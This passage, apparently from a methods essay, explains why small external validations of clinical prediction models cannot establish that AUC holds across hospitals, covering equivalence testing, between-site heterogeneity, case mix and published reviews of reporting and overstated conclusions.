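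The rule that a model is validated if the external interval includes the internal AUC has the same flaw, and it makes a model more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer patients. With 20 events and 80 non-events, an external AUC of 0.75 has an interval from 0.62 to 0.88, so the model passes. With 10 events and 40 non-events, even an AUC of 0.70 passes, but with 200 events and 800 non-events, an AUC of 0.84 fails.

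In *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which patients will need a permanent drain for fluid on the brain after a haemorrhage. The AUC was 0.894 in 228 patients at the first hospital and 0.867 in 102 patients at the second, 24 of whom had the outcome. They conclude that the external test "showed robust generalizability". By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the confidence interval for the fall in AUC runs from about −0.09 to 0.14, almost exactly as in the running example. This interval is approximate because the internal AUC came from cross-validation. The model may well work at the second hospital, but 24 events are too few to establish that it works as well there as at the first.

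### Testing for equal performance

To show that performance is the same, researchers have to reverse the usual test by assuming there is an important difference and seeing whether the data can rule it out. No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, so they first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. *Sample Size Considerations* (Alonzo, 2023), a set of teaching slides for radiologists, uses margins of −0.05 and 0.05 for the difference between two AUCs.

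An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, as *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* explains. The first test must rule out a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and the second must rule out a rise of 0.05 or more. Running both at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

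| 90% interval for the fall in AUC | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.03 | Equivalent |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Equivalent, although there is a small fall |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | An important fall |
| −0.07 to 0.13 | Undecided |

The last row is the running example, which fails the test. The p-value is 0.37 for ruling out a fall of 0.05 or more and 0.09 for ruling out a rise of that size. No external result from this study could have passed. Even if the external AUC had also been 0.88, the 90% interval would have run from −0.09 to 0.09.

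Someone who wants to use the model at the second hospital would not mind if it did better there, so the fair test of whether it kept its performance is a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out an important fall. The running example also fails this test, because the upper limit of 0.13 is far above the 0.05 margin.

The study would have needed many more patients. If the true AUC is 0.88 at both hospitals, the external test would need about 1,800 patients, 370 of them with the outcome, to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05. Showing equivalence would take about 8,600 external patients, because the internal test, with only 200 events, already accounts for most of the uncertainty that the margin allows. If both hospitals tested the same number of patients, 1,800 at each would be enough to show equivalence.

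The result also depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.15, the running example would pass, but the researchers would then be treating an AUC of 0.74 as equivalent to 0.88. According to *How to demonstrate similarity by using noninferiority and equivalence statistical testing*, a guide for radiology researchers, researchers should set the margin before the study, justify it clinically as well as statistically, and keep it conservative. A larger loss can be acceptable if the new method has another benefit, such as lower cost or less radiation.

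*Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025), a paper for psychologists, advises against deriving the margin from general labels such as "good" for an AUC above 0.8, because the importance of a difference depends on the setting. It suggests asking experts for a consensus or weighing costs against benefits. The margin doesn't have to be perfect, according to the paper, as long as researchers justify it in advance. Justifying a margin is hard for a clinical model because the AUC doesn't measure benefit to patients. A fall of 0.05 in AUC might change many treatment decisions at one threshold and almost none at another.

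Some researchers acknowledge when their data can't settle a comparison. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that an algorithm had an AUC of 0.93 and radiologists 0.88 (p = 0.15) on test sets of 161 normal breasts and 79 with malignant or benign findings. At the recall threshold suggested by the developer, the algorithm's sensitivity was 84% and the radiologists' was 90%, which was also not a significant difference. The researchers noted that the test sets were too small to show equivalence at this threshold.

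## How much one model's AUC varies between settings

Suppose the external test in the running example had been large enough to show that the model works equally well at both hospitals. Doctors at a third hospital still couldn't count on an AUC of 0.85, because a model's true AUC varies between hospitals. To measure how much it varies, researchers need models with many external validations.

The best-known collection is a registry of cardiovascular models at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues analysed 469 of its models, with 1,603 external validations in total. They estimated that the between-setting standard deviation of AUC, tau, averages about 0.055. They explain that with a tau of 0.05, a model whose AUC averages 0.70 will range from about 0.60 (poor) to about 0.80 (good) across settings.

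### Two models with long records

CRUSADE is a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with unstable angina or a certain type of heart attack. Its first external validation, a year after its development, gave an AUC of 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. Eight more validations followed. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024), a preprint by van Leeuwen and colleagues, pooled all nine and found an average AUC of 0.69, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.76. This interval lies entirely below the first one, so a doctor elsewhere who relied on the first validation might have expected too high an AUC.

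The estimate of tau for CRUSADE was 0.09. The 95% prediction interval for the true AUC in a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89, or from no better than chance to very good. The first study could have found an AUC of 0.82 without making any mistake, because that is about 1.4 taus above the average, and roughly one setting in 13 would have an AUC at least that high.

CRUSADE's tau is at the upper end of the distribution that van Leeuwen and colleagues fitted. About 95% of the models in that distribution have a tau between 0.03 and 0.09.

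EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, has 83 external validations. If researchers pool them assuming that tau is zero, the confidence interval for the AUC becomes negligibly narrow after about 50 validations, and the same interval supposedly applies to the next hospital. If they allow tau to be larger than zero, the confidence interval for the average AUC keeps shrinking as validations are added, but the prediction interval for the next hospital levels off at a width of about 3.92 taus.

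### The random-effects model

These calculations use a random-effects model, which puts the earlier sum of average, hospital departure and sampling error into symbols:

observed AUC at hospital j = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

- μ is the average true AUC across hospitals.
- uⱼ is hospital j's departure from it, with standard deviation τ (tau).
- eⱼ is the sampling error, with standard error s.

Pooling the hospitals gives an estimate of μ with a standard error S. The two intervals are

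confidence interval for the average: estimate of μ ± 1.96 × S

prediction interval for a new hospital: estimate of μ ± 1.96 × √(S² + τ²)

If k hospitals each contribute a test of the same size, S² is (s² + τ²)/k. S² falls towards zero as k grows, but the τ² term in the prediction interval does not shrink. For CRUSADE, the confidence interval implies that S is about 0.033. With a τ of 0.09, the prediction interval is 0.69 ± 0.19, which matches the published interval apart from rounding.

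### Why tau so often comes out as zero

To estimate tau, researchers compare the spread of the observed AUCs with the spread that sampling error alone would cause, and attribute only the excess to real differences between settings. A single AUC has no spread, so the usual software sets tau to zero, and the prediction interval shrinks to the ordinary confidence interval. Of the 469 models, 239 (51%) had only one external validation.

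In the running example, the interval from the second hospital alone is 0.74 to 0.96. If tau is 0.055, an interval calculated this way would contain the true AUC at a third hospital about 75% of the time. With 1,000 patients at the second hospital instead of 100, that percentage would fall to about 34%.

Two or three validations are too few to reliably estimate tau, the standard deviation of the model's true AUC between settings. Suppose two hospitals each test the model on 20 events and 80 non-events. Sampling error alone would typically make their AUCs differ by about 0.08, so if the observed difference is 0.05, the estimate of tau is zero. Even with a true tau of 0.055, the estimate would be zero about half the time.

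*Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (2026) has the same difficulty. It evaluated a deep-learning model that grades precancerous changes in the gullet from tissue slides. The model's AUCs at four hospitals were all between 0.94 and 0.96, but three of the hospitals contributed only 19 to 22 slides each, and their confidence intervals were as wide as 0.85 to 1.00. The AUCs differ by less than one would expect from sampling error alone, so an estimate of tau from these data would be zero even if the true AUCs differed considerably.

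### Borrowing tau from other models

One or two validations are too few to estimate a model's tau, but data from 469 models together can show which values are typical. Van Leeuwen and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of tau follows a normal distribution across models and fitted that distribution to the whole registry, which gave taus with a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015. They then used the distribution as a prior, the starting judgement in a Bayesian analysis. The prior supplies all the information about tau for a model with one validation, but EuroSCORE has 83 validations, and those data outweigh the prior.

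The researchers tested the method by predicting results that were already known. For each model with enough validations, they used the first one to five validations to calculate a prediction interval, then checked whether it contained the AUC observed in the next study. The interval also allowed for that study's sampling error.

The method that assumes tau is zero had poor coverage regardless of the number of validations. The ordinary random-effects method had poor coverage with one validation and approached 95% with about five, but only 15% of the models had that many. The Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout. Setting tau to 0.055 for every model did nearly as well, also with close to 95% coverage, and needs only a pocket calculator.

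Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the prior on results from the same registry they used to derive it. Because they estimated only a few parameters from 469 models, this probably makes the method look only slightly better than it is, but the test covers only cardiovascular models. The validations also come from separate publications, whose authors may have defined predictors and outcomes differently. The tau of 0.055 therefore describes variation between published validations, and AUC may vary less between hospitals that follow a common protocol.

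### The running example at a third hospital

The external test in the running example has a standard error of 0.056, about the same as a typical tau. The table gives the 95% ranges, cut off at 1, for a tau of 0.055.

| What the reader wants to know | Variance | 100 patients tested | Unlimited patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC at the second hospital | s² | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.85 exactly |
| Average AUC across hospitals | s² + τ² | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
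| AUC at a third hospital | s² + 2τ² | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

Tau counts twice in the last row because the AUCs at the second and third hospitals both differ from the average. Even if researchers tested every patient the second hospital will ever have, the AUC at the third could be about 0.15 higher or lower than at the second. Testing at an unlimited number of hospitals would reduce this margin to about 0.11.

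These ranges assume that the one external result is all we know about the model. If the model predicts a cardiovascular outcome, we also know from the registry that average AUCs in this field cluster around 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An AUC of 0.85 is high by that standard, so it is probably due in part to luck or a favourable hospital. A Bayesian calculation lowers the estimate for a third hospital to 0.78, with a range from 0.63 to 0.93. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment reduced the typical prediction error by about 0.01 when only one validation was available.

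The formula also shows that a fixed number of patients is more informative when spread across hospitals. Testing the model on 1,000 patients at one hospital would predict its AUC at a new hospital to within about 0.16. Testing it on 100 patients at each of ten hospitals would predict that AUC to within about 0.12, and would estimate the average AUC more than twice as precisely.

### Narrower case mix

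A model's AUC at a hospital can be low even when every risk it predicts is correct. Suppose that at one hospital half the patients have a 10% risk of the outcome and the other half have a 50% risk, while at another the risks are 20% and 40%. The average risk is 30% at both, and the model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Its AUC is 0.74 at the first hospital and 0.62 at the second, because the patients' risks are closer together at the second.

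A model's model-based c statistic is the AUC it would have among new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. It depends only on how those risks are distributed, so researchers can calculate it without knowing who had the outcome. The gap between the AUC at development and the model-based AUC reflects case mix, while any remaining gap between the model-based AUC and the one observed in the new patients reflects errors in the model.

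Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, used the model-based AUC to explain why performance falls. They ran 158 external validations of 104 models from the Tufts registry on patient data from clinical trials in heart failure, acute coronary syndrome and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 at development and 0.64 in the trials, and the median model-based AUC was 0.68.

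They attribute about half of the fall to case mix. Calculating from the three medians alone gives two thirds, but the medians come from slightly different sets of models because some papers did not report an AUC at development. Van Calster and colleagues put the share at one third, apparently because they counted the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 as case mix, although by the definition above that gap is due to the model.

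The share of the loss that comes from case mix also depends on the disease. For acute coronary syndrome models, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The model-based AUC was 0.71, so nearly all of the loss came from case mix. Clinical experts graded how closely each trial's patients resembled those in the model's development data. The median AUC was 0.67 in closely related trials and 0.62 in distantly related ones.

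Trials admit a narrower range of patients than hospitals do, so a fall of 0.12 in AUC is probably larger than the fall at a typical hospital. A model's AUC can also rise above its original value, for example at a specialist centre with a wide mix of mild and severe cases.

An ordinary external test averages over all its patients, so case mix can make a prediction model look unsuitable when many of them are unlike the patients it is intended for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to pick out the external patients who resemble the intended population. Across the hospitals in the study, prediction error rose as patients became less similar to those in the development data.

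### Changed relations and different measurements

The rest of the fall comes from the model being wrong about the new patients. A predictor may be associated with a different risk in another population because of factors the model leaves out, or because doctors treat patients differently. Many models based on health records also use what staff do, such as which tests they order. If one hospital orders a blood test only for patients who look very ill, the order predicts death there, but it predicts nothing at a hospital that orders the test for everybody.

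The same predictor can also mean different things to different clinicians. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. About 20% of the variation in whether a woman was recorded as using hormonal therapy came from differences between clinicians. In a later survey, the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More precise measurement doesn't necessarily help, because a model trained on rough measurements can do worse with precise ones.

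A model's AUC can also differ between patients with and without a recorded measurement. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested a neural network that predicts death in intensive care on eICU, a public database of stays at American hospitals. The AUC was 0.852 in the 65% of stays with a recorded Glasgow Coma Scale score, a measure of consciousness, and 0.775 in the rest. The two groups also differed in case mix, so the missing score may explain only part of the gap.

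### Do machine-learning models vary as much?

The Tufts registry covers models from 1990 to 2015 that a doctor could apply from the published article, which leaves out most modern machine learning. An early review of neural networks, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), compared internal and external results for published imaging algorithms. About 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% lost more than 10%, according to a later study that quotes the review, *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* Yu and colleagues couldn't pool the results because the diseases, scans and performance measures differed too much. The external datasets were typically smaller, so sampling error accounts for some of the apparent losses and gains.

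*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care, of which 84 had tested the model at a new hospital. In the pooled results, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. But 83% of the validated studies used one or both of the same two American databases, so the average is weak evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

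Both reviews compare different models, each tested in one or a few places. Estimating tau requires testing the same model at many sites, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to doing so.

- Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected tests of the machine-learning models that Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, provides to hospitals.
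- *COMBIO* (2026) tested a score that an automated search had built from routine laboratory results on hospitals in eICU.
- *Saga* (2026) presents a model that predicts the course of cancer, and left out one medical centre at a time to test it.
- *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) did the same with eight Alzheimer's research centres.

| Model | Sites | AUC | Between-site standard deviation |
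|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | 9 hospitals | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Epic deterioration index | 7 hospitals | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.04 |
| COMBIO, death | 112 hospitals | median 0.70 | about 0.03 |
| Saga, cancer progression | centres left out in turn | mean 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Alzheimer's model, 3 years | 8 centres left out in turn | mean 0.96 | 0.02 |

The Epic results show this variation most clearly because each of the nine hospitals tested the sepsis model on 34,000 to 234,000 admissions. Sampling error is therefore negligible, and the spread in AUC is almost entirely due to real differences between hospitals. The two lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. A rough prediction interval for the AUC at a tenth hospital is 0.51 to 0.80. Epic had reported an interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and the AUCs at all nine hospitals were below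 it.

The COMBIO figure is a rough calculation. The middle half of the hospitals had AUCs between 0.674 and 0.725, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04, and 55% of the variance was due to real differences between hospitals. Together these give a tau of about 0.03. That is smaller than in the cardiovascular registry, perhaps because all the hospitals' data came from one database with a common format.

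I² is the percentage of variance due to real differences rather than sampling error. For the Epic sepsis model it was 99.7%, mostly because the hospitals were so large that hardly any sampling error remained. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* points out that I² doesn't give the range of AUCs to expect in different settings. That range comes from a prediction interval.

The two lowest figures in the table need the most caution. Leaving out one centre at a time requires a new model for each centre, so the results describe a method of training on several centres rather than one finished model. The Alzheimer's model's AUC is also so close to the maximum that it has little room to vary. The model misranked 3.8% of pairs on average, and the standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points is half of that.

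Even a large number of hospitals isn't enough to show how much a model's AUC varies between settings if each hospital is small. The neural network for deaths in intensive care had a median AUC of 0.824 across 115 hospitals, with the middle half between 0.776 and 0.858. A hospital could qualify with 100 stays and 10 deaths, and the AUC at a hospital of that size has a standard error of about 0.08. Among such hospitals, sampling error alone would spread the middle half of AUCs more widely than the range observed.

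The same study shows that a model's design affects how well it transfers. An earlier version of the network had a median AUC of 0.730 in these hospitals, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.817 on the same variables. The hospitals and data were the same, so the earlier network's poor result was partly due to its design.

Taus for machine-learning models range from 0.02 to 0.07, similar to the registry's 0.055. There are too few studies to say whether neural networks vary more than regression models when the test sites are equally diverse. Until there are more, 0.055 is a reasonable starting value for a model with one external test. It may be too high for hospitals that share a data format, and it can be too low, as with the Epic sepsis model.

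### "Validated" models and local testing

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from this kind of variation that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. EuroSCORE is one of their examples of change over time. Across 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. But at the start of the period it predicted an average risk of death of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. Good results from tens of locations would be reassuring, but they would not guarantee good performance at the next one.

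Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *All models are local*, proposing to replace external validation with recurring local validation. Before using a model, each hospital would test it on its own past patients, or record its predictions for a while without showing them to doctors. It would then repeat the test regularly and adjust the model when performance slipped. They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they're available, not because they represent the places where the model will be used. They also don't think universal performance is a sensible goal. If a model for hospital readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how that was possible, given how different the patients and the care are.

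Van Calster and colleagues also recommend testing a model locally before it goes into use. However, they want more studies across many sites, while Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation may not be necessary.

Under the random-effects model, researchers who knew a model's average AUC and its tau of 0.055 exactly could predict its AUC at one particular hospital to within about 0.11. A local test with 20 events and 80 non-events is about equally accurate, so for that hospital, testing 100 local patients is about as informative as an unlimited number of tests elsewhere. This is a strong argument for local testing, but it weakens as tau gets smaller. With a tau of 0.03, the local test would need about 350 patients to match the evidence from elsewhere.

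A local test and studies at other sites are most useful together. Suppose many earlier tests had put the average AUC at 0.80, and the second hospital in the running example then observed 0.85. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 0.82, with a range from 0.75 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.96 from the local test alone. The average and the tau needed for this calculation come from the studies at other sites.

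A hospital can also use local data to correct a model. In the trial data, Gulati and colleagues looked at treatment thresholds between half and twice the average risk. At least one threshold in that range made 91% of the original models worse than treating everybody or nobody. This fell to 73% after they shifted each model's risks to match the local event rate, and to 53% after they also corrected the calibration slope. Neither correction changes the order of the patients, so the AUC would stay the same despite the improvement.

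A small hospital may need years to collect 20 events, though, and a company that sells a model has to show some evidence before any customer has tested it. After deployment, if doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the outcome, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. A recurring test could therefore also show a falling AUC because the model is useful.

Models trained on data from several hospitals still need testing at others. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) found that models for antibiotic resistance built at Stanford transferred unevenly to three other hospitals. The researchers then trained new models on data from all four. Across seven antibiotics and the four hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.610 to 0.873, with a median of 0.765. The researchers state that these AUCs measure performance at hospitals that contributed training data, not transfer to a new one.

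Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model. One extra hospital can't show how much the AUC varies, and researchers with several datasets may report the one that gives the best result.

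## What published papers report and claim

A reader needs at least the number of events and a confidence interval to judge an external AUC. Many published papers leave out one or both, and many draw conclusions that are more confident than their results justify. The evidence comes from close readings of single papers and from reviews, in which researchers collect papers by fixed rules and record what each one reports.

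### External validation in cancer research

The most recent large review covers cancer. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, searched MEDLINE for prediction-model studies published in June and July 2023. The review came out in a journal in August 2026, and a 2026 preprint with the same title is an earlier version. Of 287 studies, 89 (31%) included an external validation, and only three validated a model without also developing one.

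Of the 89 studies, one reported a sample-size calculation, although Pavlou, Snell and their colleagues had published methods for it two years earlier. Fifty-two studies (58%) reported confidence intervals for their performance measures, and 57 (64%) assessed calibration. Only 22 explicitly described how the researchers had calculated the predictions in the validation data. In the others, readers may be unable to tell whether the researchers applied the finished model unchanged or refitted it, which would mean the test was not an external validation.

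The studies' claims may be correct despite these gaps. Researchers who use an existing database can't choose its size, and a very large test set is adequate even without a sample-size calculation. An AUC reported without a confidence interval may still be precise, and readers can work out a rough interval if they have the number of events.

In 31 of the 89 studies, the validation data came in clusters, such as patients from several centres, but none of the 31 examined whether performance differed between centres or subgroups. Those data could have given a first estimate of the between-setting standard deviation, which readers can't calculate from a pooled AUC.

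Whittle and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes treat external validation as a procedural step. Consistent with this, 32 of the 89 studies split their data by period or place instead of finding a separate dataset.

### Has practice changed since 2010?

*External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 78 articles published in 2010 in a set of 119 widely read clinical journals. Both reviews excluded studies that had only split their data at random. The table compares the two reviews.

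| | 2010, all specialties (78 articles) | 2023, oncology (89 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested a model without developing one | 45 (58%) | 3 (3%) |
| Assessed calibration | 25 (32%) | 57 (64%) |
| Assessed clinical utility | 1 (1%) | 33 (37%) |
| Gave confidence intervals | 40 (51%) | 52 (58%) |

Researchers now assess calibration and clinical utility far more often. Confidence intervals are only slightly more common, and that rise may not be real. The 2010 count includes only intervals for the AUC, which 21 of the 78 articles did not report. Among the 57 that did, 70% gave an interval.

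Studies that only test an existing model have become much rarer. This might be because the earlier review covered only leading journals. The choice of specialty doesn't explain it, because 15 of the 22 oncology articles from 2010 only tested an existing model.

The decline matters because developers tend to report better results for their own models. In the 2010 articles, the mean external AUC was 0.78 when the validation team included a developer of the model and 0.72 when it didn't. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers sometimes publish only the validations that went well. Independent teams may also have chosen harder populations, so the 0.06 gap can't be attributed to bias alone.

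External test sets in 2010 had a median of 106 events, enough for an AUC interval about 0.1 wide, with a range of 6 to 42,408. Nearly half the datasets had fewer than 100 events, and 16 articles didn't report the number of events.

Groot, Bindels and colleagues (2021), in *Availability and reporting quality of external validations of machine-learning prediction models*, found that researchers had externally validated 10 of 59 models for outcomes of orthopaedic surgery. The median external dataset had 274 patients, and 17 of the 18 validation studies had an author who also developed the model. Only four studies fully met the reporting item on performance measures with confidence intervals.

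Groot and colleagues found that all 18 studies "retained good discrimination", which they defined as an AUC above 0.70, a fall in AUC of less than 0.10 from the development study, or both. This standard doesn't account for sampling error, so the running example would pass it easily, even with only five events. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the models worked elsewhere.

*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews 33 studies of imaging models, nine of which included an external validation. The median AUC was 0.81 for internally validated models and 0.75 for externally validated ones. Eight of those nine studies used the same external dataset, so the external results provide little evidence of how much performance varies between settings.

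### Reporting guidelines and reporting practice

In 2015, Collins and others published TRIPOD, a checklist of what a prediction-model paper should report. *TRIPOD statement*, a preliminary comparison of papers from before and after the checklist, found no significant improvement in overall reporting in the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors. Methods did improve. For example, more of the later studies described an external validation, and more assessed both the AUC and calibration. The comparison can't show whether TRIPOD caused these changes, because methods were changing for other reasons too.

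In *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) found that only 13 of 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 cited a reporting guideline. Six of the 18 orthopaedic studies mentioned TRIPOD, but none included the completed checklist.

More recent papers have some of the same gaps. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies* (Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 15 newest papers on each of cancer diagnosis, treatment and prognosis from a search that ended in January 2025. Of these 45, 98% reported no sample-size calculation and 96% did not report whether performance varied between groups or settings. Many of the 45 may have developed a model without testing it externally, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the 89 validation studies.

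Smiley and colleagues also rated 89% of the papers as having a low risk of bias, using PROBAST, a standard tool. Groot and colleagues used the same tool and rated 17 of their 18 studies as high risk, mainly because the studies had fewer than 100 events or no measure of calibration. The two teams probably applied the tool differently, since machine-learning research is unlikely to have improved that much in four years. The number of events is a better guide to the precision of an external AUC than the rating is.

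Collins and Riley helped write the sample-size methods and also co-wrote the 2026 oncology review and two reviews of overstated conclusions, so they are judging other researchers by standards they helped set. The teams led by Groot and Smiley, which had no part in setting those standards, found similar omissions.

### Uncertainty as a search term

Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, report much lower figures than the other reviews. Of 6,459 articles on machine learning published from 2010 to 2023 in nine leading medical informatics journals, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation, 17 (0.3%) mentioned uncertainty quantification, and one mentioned both.

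These figures come from searches of titles, abstracts and keywords, not from reading the papers. The searches would miss a study that tested its model at a second hospital without using a phrase such as "external validation", and would count an article that only called for external validation. The uncertainty search used the phrases "uncertainty quantification", "uncertainty management" and "uncertainty evaluation", so it would miss a paper that gave a confidence interval for every external AUC but used none of them. The 0.3% shows that authors rarely use these phrases, but it is almost no guide to how often they report confidence intervals.

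The denominator includes any article that mentions machine learning, including reviews and work on outlining organs in scans. The share that mentioned external validation ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 22% in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The 31% in the oncology review is a better guide for prediction models because its reviewers read the studies.

Marconi and Cabitza also point out that readers can learn little from confidence intervals about whether the patients are representative. They want specialist journals to accept only studies that include an external validation and give the uncertainty of every performance estimate. Reporting the uncertainty would take authors almost no extra work, but requiring external validation is more doubtful, for the reasons Van Calster and colleagues gave.

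They also write that some external validation is always better than none, and that as few as 100 cases can be informative. That many cases can be enough to detect a collapse in performance. If the model in the running example had done no better than chance at the second hospital, a test on 100 patients would almost certainly have shown it, but the same test would not have revealed a fall from 0.88 to 0.80. Marconi and Cabitza go too far when they call a model externally valid if its performance stays stable by a hypothesis test or confidence intervals, because a model can meet that standard too easily when the test set is small.

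### How reviewers define and count overstatement

Researchers who study overstated conclusions call them "spin". The term covers any reporting, deliberate or not, that gives readers a more favourable view than the results justify.

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, looked for spin in 62 papers from 2019. They searched each paper for strong words such as "excellent", "perfect", "optimal" and "novel", then read the context to decide whether the evidence justified them. They found at least one overly strong or leading word in 35 papers (56%). The results did not match the analyses described in the methods section in 15 papers (24%), usually because the researchers had added analyses.

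Comparisons between models were another common problem. Of the 36 papers that developed more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion, none with a sample-size calculation for detecting a difference. In 20 of the 32, the researchers named a better model without explicitly comparing it with the others. The MICCAI papers on image analysis showed a similar pattern.

In the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the abstracts that reported an AUC or a similar measure gave no confidence interval or other indication of precision. In the main text, the figure was 65%. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the model for daily practice, and 20 of those models had no external validation. In the main text, 74 of 133 studies recommended clinical use without having externally validated the model.

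In these reviews, the last two counts are the strongest evidence of overstatement, because it takes little judgement to tell whether a paper has an external validation. The 56% depends more on how the reviewers interpreted words and context, and a paper with one inflated adjective may still have a sound conclusion.

Neither review measures how often researchers use a small external test to claim that a model generalises, which is the question raised by the running example. Only 14 of the 62 oncology papers included an external validation, and the other review's clearest counts are of studies without one.

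*SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) could help reviewers count cases of spin, which it defines as mismatches between a study's findings and the way its paper describes them. It lists seven spin practices and 14 "facilitators" of spin, which eight researchers agreed on in a series of meetings. Spin practices include drawing a conclusion that ignores the small number of events in the data and claiming that a model will work in a setting where nobody has tested it. Facilitators are omissions that force readers to make assumptions. Missing confidence intervals count as a facilitator because the omission alone doesn't prove that a conclusion is wrong.

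The framework also covers spin against existing models. Researchers sometimes justify developing a new model by reporting that an older one had a low AUC on their own patients. If the test set is small or the case mix is narrow, that low AUC is no better evidence than a high one would be. Andaur Navarro and colleagues warn that judging spin remains partly subjective and that the list is not a scoring tool. Other researchers have begun to adopt the framework, for example in the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, a planned review of models for intensive care.

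### Five small external tests

These five papers, each with an external test set of 35 to 102 patients, show in detail how a conclusion can go beyond its data. They aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

The table shows each published 95% interval next to one recomputed from the AUC and the group sizes with the Hanley-McNeil approximation. Where only the total number of patients is known, the calculation assumes that half had the outcome, which gives nearly the narrowest interval possible. The recomputed intervals are symmetric around the AUC, except where they are cut off at 1.

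| What the model predicts | External patients | Events | AUC | Published interval | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome in diabetic kidney disease | 58 | assumed 29 | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Treatment benefit after stroke | 86 | assumed 43 | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Age-related hearing loss | 92 | 45 or 50 | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
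| Need for a permanent drain after a brain haemorrhage | 102 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Brain injury in preterm infants | 35 | assumed 17 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.00 |

*Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease* tested four models on 58 external patients. The AUCs were between 0.824 and 0.834, higher than in the internal validation. The paper concludes that this demonstrates "strong generalizability and robustness", even though the external patients differed from the development patients in three characteristics, including the grade of hypertension.

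The data support the narrower conclusion that the models rank patients in this external group better than chance, with a true AUC between about 0.7 and 0.9. The agreement between the four models adds little evidence because all four ranked the same 58 patients. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 would take about 270 patients, even if half of them had the outcome.

**Stroke.** *Individualized Treatment in Distal and Medium Vessel Occlusion Stroke* presents a model to help doctors choose between clot removal and medication. The researchers write that measures from 1,000 bootstrap samples "confirmed robust generalizability". Bootstrapping can't confirm generalizability because it only resamples the same 86 patients. The bootstrap interval for the AUC, 0.63 to 0.84, is compatible with a weak model.

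The researchers also claim "exceptional external reliability" because the model's recommendations matched a second model's for 89.5% of patients, but two models can agree and both be wrong. An AUC also can't show that the recommended treatment was the better one, since each patient received only one of the two treatments.

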